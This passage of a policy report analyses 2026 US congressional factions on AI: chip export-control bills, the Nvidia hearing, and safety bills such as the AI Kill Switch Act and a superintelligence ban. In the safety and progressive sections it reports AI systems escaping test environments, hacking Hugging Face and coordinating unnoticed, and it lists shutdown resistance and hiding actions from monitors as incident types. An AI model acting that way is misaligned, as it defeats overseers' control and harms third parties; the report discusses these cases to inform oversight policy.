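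A Chinese company can also avoid export controls by renting time over the internet on chips located outside China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals. In the Senate, Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has backed language against remote access, and the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions on remote access too. All these bills leave most other dealings with China alone, whereas a 2025 bill from Hawley would have ended almost all American cooperation with China on AI.

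### Industry's objections

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September 2026 asking them to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence bill. The council and its allies wrote that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm. They thought foreign customers would stop trusting American products. Anthropic was a notable exception to the lobbying, according to Axios reporting cited by Roll Call.

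Foreign buyers could well be nervous about a chip that reports its location to Washington. But when Cotton introduced the bill in 2025, he argued that better security would let the United States sell its technology to more countries, because officials would have less reason to fear that the chips would end up in China. That is plausible for a country like Malaysia, where buyers face suspicion over smuggling. Buyers in close allies, who can already get chips without tracking, would gain much less.

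Nvidia and other companies also said that nobody had tested the tracking technology and that it might not work. Nvidia made that objection hard to defend on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own chip-tracking software. Huang told senators that the software could help detect smuggling but warned that some customers and countries might refuse it. A legal requirement would prevent some of those refusals, because customers who rejected tracking could not get the chips.

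American industry groups raised a different objection to the equipment bill, saying that threatening allies would damage diplomacy. The Dutch government also objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The sponsors then softened the bill somewhat. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Congress moves towards tightening restrictions on AI chip sales to China* (2026), the latest text requires talks with key allies before the United States imposes its rules on their companies. Faisal says allies would have 150 days to align their controls. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised text would allow it to do so with American permission.

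That concession could matter a great deal. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so whoever grants the permissions would decide how long China's existing factories kept running well. An administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could grant permissions generously.

### From the 2025 defence bill to the 2026 one

The hawks' main route has been the NDAA, and their first attempt failed. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, which it passed in October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), and hardly any of those 77 senators can have voted for the bill because of chips. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the measure, with support from the White House. Negotiators for the two chambers left it out of the final bill that December, so no member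 had to vote against it.

Hawks had more committee support in 2026. Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January by 42 votes to 2, and a House version of Cotton's bill in March by 42 to 0. In July, Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Senators moved to add the Chip Security and MATCH acts at the same stage. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

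Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to put Cotton's bill in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that senators add to a bill all at once. Ricketts's bill was also included. But the defence bill stalled until after the November elections. In September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The hawks had reason to worry, because the GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's bill before negotiators dropped it.

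Then Nvidia lost much of its influence in Washington. Huang resigned in November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, but Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive 11 days later. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of helping China get restricted chips. They also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Even before Huang resigned, senior lawmakers of both parties were citing the allegations about him to press for tighter controls, as IANS reported in *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). On 12 November Johnson said he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for doing so.

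Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. His committee oversees export controls. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report that Political Wire quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package, with only small changes. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the package.

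The scandal was probably decisive in getting the bills this far, but they already had support. Mast's committee had voted months earlier, and so had the House on remote access. From November, a senator or negotiator who helped Nvidia in private had more to fear if it became public.

Trump could still veto the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects him to sign because Trump wants the bill's military spending and more money for the war with Iran. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Scott's approval now makes that estimate look low.

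A vote on the whole defence bill will show little about which senators support chip controls, and the votes on individual bills were too one-sided to distinguish committed hawks from members who saw no reason to object. Sponsorship is better evidence of the positions of Cotton, Banks, Ricketts, Schumer and Kim.

### The split with Trump

Trump agrees with the hawks about the most advanced chips, and has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell or its successor, Vera Rubin. The 18-month ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would put that policy into law, so he could not drop it during a negotiation.

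China hawks disagree about exports of older chips and about who should set chip policy. The Trump administration has loosened some export controls, letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China. Roll Call described it as trying to balance security against American dominance of the world AI market. During Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Warren said that Congress should set chip policy by law and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

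The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad and that Trump had the strictest export controls in modern history. Biden's officials did allow Nvidia to sell some chips in China, so Schumer's claim about Trump being the first is disputable. His claim about negotiation is stronger, since Trump has dealt with chips and trade in the same talks with Beijing.

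Republican hawks have mostly criticized Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The Korea Times reported that a growing number of lawmakers blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. The administration has since moved somewhat towards the hawks' position. In November, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, the Commerce Department issued a rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips to train advanced models.

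### Huang before the Senate

Scott opened the Banking Committee's hearing with Huang on 3 December by saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". He described smuggling, sales through third countries and remote access as ways around the rules. He also described the issue as bipartisan.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded to Scott that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers with links to the Chinese military. Huang said of the final users, "They're not my customers," and added that identifying them was a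 real problem.

His answer to Kim was a good argument for Cotton's bill, whether or not he meant it as one. If the manufacturer cannot tell who ends up with its chips, a promise not to sell to smugglers will not keep the chips out of China. Tracking would help against physical smuggling, but much less against a Chinese company renting chips in a properly registered data centre in Singapore, which is why the remote-access provisions matter.

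Republicans were as hard on Huang as Democrats were, even though Trump had helped him return to his job. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and wanted subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked Huang why he supported selling any chips to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He replied that older American chips should be free to compete abroad where the government allowed it, which Britt called "totally unacceptable".

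After Huang said that American companies should get the most advanced chips, which was close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, Banks brought up Nvidia's earlier opposition to the bill. He said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, and reminded Huang that he had called it harmful to the United States. Huang said he did not recall the remark or know the details of the bill.

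Warren went furthest, accusing Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify his sales. That same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Some Republicans seemed willing to let the inquiry reach the administration. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Political Wire ran a headline that Cotton would pursue the Nvidia investigation even if it implicated Trump. These are stronger signs of independence than a speech against China, because a Republican could lose the president's goodwill over them. A vote to override him would be a stronger sign still, but no Republican hawk has yet had to cast one on chips.

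### Hawks who also fear losing control of AI

At a hearing on 25 June 2025, some members of Moolenaar's select committee took seriously the possibility that AI might not do what its owner wants, whereas many hawks talk about it as a weapon that will. The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", reflected the usual concern with competition. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for tighter chip controls, but he also wanted the federal government to test powerful models for dangerous abilities.

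Krishnamoorthi said that no company, American or Chinese, should release an advanced system before people knew it was safe. He was working on a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to follow human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of such a system. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later joined Lieu on the "kill switch" bill, asked how the United States should prepare for AI that does its own research and development.

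A few questions at one hearing are weak evidence of a committee's views, let alone a faction's, and a select committee of this kind cannot send bills to the floor. Moran is the most telling case because he later backed a specific restriction on American developers, which few members who care only about beating China would do.

The two fears produce different views of a Chinese lead. A hawk who worries only about Chinese power would feel safer if the United States built superintelligence first. Someone who shares Tokuda's worry would have reason to fear the first such system whichever country built it, and so to want Beijing to control its own developers. Chip controls can slow those developers down, but making them careful would require China's cooperation, and members disagree about whether chip controls make that cooperation easier or harder to get.

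Any hawk, including one who fears loss of control, would still ask how the United States could know that China was keeping its word. The smuggling that Huang acknowledged gives them reason to be suspicious, because it took place under rules that the United States wrote and enforced, and a limit on training inside China would be much harder to check.

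## Members who focus on the risks of advanced AI

Safety-minded members would want rules for American AI developers even if China had no AI industry. They think a few very capable systems could help someone kill large numbers of people, or could act against the wishes of the people running them. They also doubt that a company can judge its own model fairly, since it loses money when a problem it finds delays a release. So they want outsiders to test a system before the public can use it.

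In 2026 these members could cite real incidents. Lieu and Moran cited two in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a release from Lieu's office. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commerce Department had also used an export law against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Roll Call (2026) reported in July that the controls temporarily blocked access to the models. These cases show that a company can lose control of a system for a time, even during a test. But breaking into a website is far less serious than causing mass death, and members who fear mass death are relying on a forecast of what later systems will do.

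### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley published their first plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, in September 2023, when they led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology. They proposed an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses like facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report harmful incidents. They also wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm, and to use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from China and Russia.

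In April 2024 four other senators proposed a narrower plan: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. It left aside jobs, bias and misinformation and dealt only with the extreme risk that AI could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. The rules would apply only to the largest models, whose developers would have to notify the government before training them and get a licence before releasing them. Sellers of large amounts of computing hardware would also have to report to the government. The senators offered several options for which agency would be in charge, including the Commerce and Energy departments.

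They sent this plan to the leaders of Schumer's working group, who released a much more tentative roadmap a month later. In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned their plan into a bill, but that Congress ended within weeks and Romney retired.

### Three current proposals

The present bills are more detailed than the frameworks, and they differ a good deal in how much power they would give the government.

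| | Hawley and Blumenthal: S. 2938 | Lieu and Moran: AI Kill Switch Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy: SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training | $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that took over $100 million of computing power | Frontier models |
| Main duties | Join federal testing and hand over materials | Be able to shut the system down; report incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks |
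| Agency | Energy Department | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Civil penalties |
| Sponsors at release | One Republican, one Democrat | One Democrat, one Republican | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Progress | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Outline in November 2026, draft text in December |

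Unless Congress passes them by January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which could make the threshold slow to change. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold.

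Developers above the threshold would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. On request, they would give the department the system's code, training data and weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. The department would then run classified tests, with experts attacking the system as a skilled criminal or foreign agent might. It would look for signs that the system could escape control, deceive its operators, threaten infrastructure or serve as a weapon for an adversary. It would also look for "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test can measure well. Hawley cares about these too, and *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from his office,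 listed labour protections beside national security.

After testing, the developer would get a report, but the department could not fail a system. The bill bars a company from releasing a model only if the company has not joined the programme or has withheld materials, and it does not require the tests to finish before release. A company could apparently cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The bill is much weaker than the licence requirement the same two senators wanted in 2023.

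The bill could still lead to stronger rules. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, called it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation, and noted that it provides no new money. That prediction seems too certain, since Congress could ignore the recommendations and let the programme expire after seven years.

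Hawley made a modest case for the bill in September 2026. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The administration has since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a release. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This ought to help Hawley with Republicans, who could vote to put into law what Trump's officials already do, but it could equally let them argue that no law is needed.

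The bill has not advanced since it was referred to Cruz's committee on the day it was introduced, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. The sponsors argued in their September 2026 letter to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported.

### Power to order a shutdown

Lieu and Moran focus more on what happens after something goes wrong than on testing. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop their systems from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. The department would also have to revisit the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which makes this bill easier to keep current than Hawley's.

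The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a system killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage through conduct its developer did not intend. They also include cases without damage, such as a system resisting a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

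The secretary could order anything from restrictions on some accounts to a complete shutdown, in proportion to the incident, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

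Lieu argued in an op-ed that the government now has no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world", and that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." This is a good argument for settling the steps in advance. But his bill is narrower than his description of it. Although he wrote that the government could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", the text allows an emergency order only after an incident.

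The difference matters for both cases that he and Moran cited. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models because of what they were able to do. Ability alone is not a covered incident under the bill, so Homeland Security apparently could not have used its emergency power there. The OpenAI case is less clear, because the bill excludes events during "structured testing" and OpenAI's model was in a test when it escaped. A lawyer for the developer would certainly cite that exclusion, though Lieu could fairly reply that a model that breaks into another company's systems has left the test.

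The bill also does not require testing before release. A shutdown order would do little once a developer had published a model's weights, because other people could run copies on their own machines. Homeland Security would have to consider how developers make weights available, but the bill does not solve that problem.

In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August report on his office's website, Lieu said the hacking by AI agents made the bill urgent. His office cited polling in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. Respondents had little apparent reason to oppose that, so the figure is weak evidence of how voters would weigh the costs. Lieu has also prepared for the possibility that the bill fails. Solender reported that he had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House,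 and Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take over Congress in January.

### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California released an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah on 19 November 2026. The bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. The government could impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not specify a size threshold for models or an amount for the penalties. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

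Jacobs stated the faction's case most plainly: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy made a milder case, saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release and stressing that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards.

The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because a developer's own staff and agents may work with a model for months before the public sees it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against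 other people.

The draft goes furthest in regulating the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what goes into building them. The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would start only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. That delay is a serious flaw for people who think the danger could arrive within a year or two.

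In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations, from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Thune and Schumer (ARI, 2026). As a minimum, they asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Hawley's bill has no binding safety standards, and Lieu's has neither standards for the models themselves nor audits before release. By Hashim's account, the SAFE AI draft would come close to meeting all three requests.

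There are other strong bills besides the SAFE AI Act. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed a licensing system in the Senate, and Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three, though it has just one Republican backer.

### Objections about China and large companies

The most common objection, which Johnson makes, is that rules at home would let China catch up. Moran answers that a safeguard need not slow anyone down. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when he and Lieu introduced their bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argued that customers would trust American systems in riskier work if developers could reliably stop those systems.

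That is a fair defence of the kill switch, since a company that has spent $100 million on computing power can afford a way to turn the system off and probably wants one anyway. It is a poor defence of the SAFE AI draft, because a limit on how fast capabilities may grow is meant to slow developers down. Beyer spoke of "responsible AI innovation", which does not really answer Johnson's point. A better reply would be that speed is not worth having if the United States loses control of what it builds, or that China should accept the same limit.

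The other objection is that regulation protects the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and may help write the rules. Altman gave critics some grounds for this objection when he told Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023 that he favoured a licensing agency. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

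Lieu and Moran's proposal protects small developers fairly well. Its revenue threshold excludes start-ups, and Homeland Security would have to consider the burden on small businesses when revising the definitions. Academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt. For a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine of $20 million a day would be about 15 times its daily revenue from the system, giving it a strong reason to comply with an order.

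Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is more open to the complaint. It has no revenue threshold, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A start-up that adapted a very large open model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it and face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $27 million a day and could treat that minimum as a cost of doing business, but the start-up could not.

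### From domestic rules to an international agreement

Homeland Security could order a company in San Francisco, but not a company in Hangzhou, to shut down a model. A member who fears that any country might lose control of AI therefore has a reason to want commitments from China. However, neither S. 2938 nor the Kill Switch Act has a clause on international agreements, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not mention China or such agreements when they announced their outline. Members have addressed talks with China more directly in letters.

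Hawley's 2025 bill to end almost all American cooperation with China on AI makes him an unlikely early supporter of an agreement binding both countries to limits on AI, although a senator could reject joint research and still accept such limits. Blumenthal joined him in 2023 in proposing to deny China advanced AI. Blumenthal could hold that position and still support an agreement, but the proposal isn't evidence that he does.

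Lieu and Beyer have a more relevant record. In 2023 both sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It would have bound only the United States, but they would have little reason to oppose the same promise if China made it as well. The bill doesn't establish whether they would accept a cap on frontier models. The Kill Switch Act doesn't establish this for Lieu either, since it would let development continue at full speed. It is also unclear whether Moran would accept a cap, since he wants safeguards that still let America move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues' summary of his December op-ed.

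Beyer called the SAFE AI outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world", but that is too vague to count as support for a treaty. Jacobs and Maloy spoke only of protections at home. Their draft is still the most useful of the three to anyone negotiating with Beijing. If the two governments agreed to limit how fast AI capabilities grew, the draft would already give the Commerce Department the power to hold American companies to the limit. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill could help with verification because it would require the energy secretary to propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. American inspectors would need to do similar monitoring in China, and Congress cannot give them the power to do it there.

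## Critics of the technology companies on the left and the right

Progressive tech critics and populist conservatives object mainly to the power of the companies that build AI. On the left, the main figures are Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Warren, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. On the right, they are Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who left the House in January 2026. The two groups make similar complaints about the industry, but Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Hawley has tried to cut off American AI from China.

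### The progressive case

Sanders argues that a few billionaires are deciding how everyone else will live, and he draws much of his evidence from their own statements. He wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill to halt data centre construction. Its findings cite Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and a prediction by Jim Farley, the head of Ford, that half of all white-collar jobs in the country would disappear within a decade. The bill also gives the net worth of five of the men it names, starting with Elon Musk's $826.6 billion.

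These predictions are weak evidence of how many jobs will disappear. An executive who sells AI, or who wants investors to expect a smaller payroll, has a reason to exaggerate. But the predictions make it awkward for the industry to call Sanders an alarmist, and his argument about ownership does not depend on the exact number. He argues that if AI takes over a large share of paid work, the income from that work will go mostly to the owners of the systems unless Congress intervenes. In June 2026 he proposed a publicly owned investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

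Progressives also object to harm AI is already doing. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the data centre bill, she cited immigration agents who use AI to watch Americans and people who use it to make sexual images of women and children (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). Markey proposed in 2024 that the government measure AI's effects on the environment. In a 2026 poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

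Over the same year, Sanders gave more weight to the risk of losing control of AI. In August he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported. He reminded them that each of their companies had once said it would stop or pause if its systems became too dangerous. By September he was citing the OpenAI agents that had escaped their restrictions in July. More than a thousand of them had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

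Sanders therefore now shares the safety-minded members' main worry, loss of control over AI, but he sees it as one more result of letting rich men race each other for profit. Warren, who also wants to keep advanced chips from China, backed a pause on advanced AI on 16 September, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

### Stopping data centre construction

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the data centre bill on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House on 24 June. As soon as it became law, companies would have to stop building or upgrading AI data centres, even on projects already under way. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling, whatever the owner says they are for.

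Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that required the government to approve AI products before release, prevented job losses from AI and shared the companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. Congress would also have to say expressly that the moratorium was over.

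These conditions would give progressives a lot of bargaining power. Progressives lack the 60 Senate votes to pass a law sharing AI wealth, but once the moratorium was in force, they would need only 41 to block any law ending it. Companies that wanted to build data centres would have to accept worker protections they could otherwise ignore. But some of the conditions may be impossible to meet in full. A law can forbid subsidies, but it is hard to see how one could ensure that no large data centre ever harms the environment.

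Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, replied that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Most members of Congress would rather address only electricity bills. The House was due in mid-September to consider the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to shield households from cost increases linked to data centres, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the moratorium bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

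The bill's export provision, which has had less attention, would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands at home. Few countries, if any, have all of these laws, so the ban would immediately apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. It would be broader than anything the China hawks have proposed.

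China could in principle regain access by changing its laws, so Sanders's ban is partly an incentive to regulate. But Beijing would have to make major concessions. It would have to let communities reject data centres, and it would have to guarantee union jobs in a country where the only legal unions belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

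The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most mental tasks or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away people's power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The first definition may have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

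The difference in wording matters because some companies think they are close to matching people. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). The ban might therefore have covered a product already on sale under the summary's wording. OpenAI would have a better defence under the later wording, though officials would still have to decide what counts as "most" tasks and which people to compare the system with.

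Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, so regulators would have to rely on warning signs, which the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that show these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a sign for the department to watch for. A strict ban would be much harder on the industry, because developers would have to prove that a model never deceives anyone. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder approach in many cases, with the new agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities.

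The pause would apply to systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's testing bill with Blumenthal. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and said he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

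Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The president would choose the department's secretary, subject to the Senate's consent. Trump opposes new restrictions on the industry. Leaving posts empty would prolong a pause he dislikes, so he would have more reason to appoint people who would write weak rules quickly. The charter system's protection of the public would depend on these officials, and progressives who distrust both Trump and the companies would be giving a great deal of power to a department that Trump would staff and the companies would lobby.

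The department would work with the State Department to seek agreements that ban superintelligence worldwide. The sponsors also mention coordination with allies and export controls to stop other countries from building it. But the American ban and pause would apply whether or not other countries adopted their own. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The March data centre bill quotes two of them, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as supporters of a slowdown, although both supported one only if other countries slowed down too.

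ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban "a profound mistake" (2026) because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. That is a strong objection to the pause, which would cover systems with ordinary commercial uses. The objection is weaker against the ban if, as Sanders believes, nobody could control a superintelligence well enough to get those benefits.

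The bill has some support inside the industry, including from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was not speaking for the company. But Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Republicans looking for a reason to vote no could point out that even an ally on the international question did not endorse the domestic ban.

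### The populist conservative case

Hawley complains that technology companies profit from other people's children, work and ideas and escape the consequences. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. In October they proposed keeping minors away from AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. In November he joined Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill that would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Most of these proposals are consistent with views Sanders already holds.

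Hawley prefers to address AI harms through lawsuits. At a hearing on rogue AI in late September 2026, he said companies should be liable for harm their models cause, and Democrats praised him for it, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarised Politico's reporting. Liability appeals to conservatives who distrust Washington because it needs no new department and a jury in Missouri can decide the case. But liability, like the existing laws that Cruz relies on, would be little use after a catastrophe, which helps explain why Hawley also wants federal testing of advanced models.

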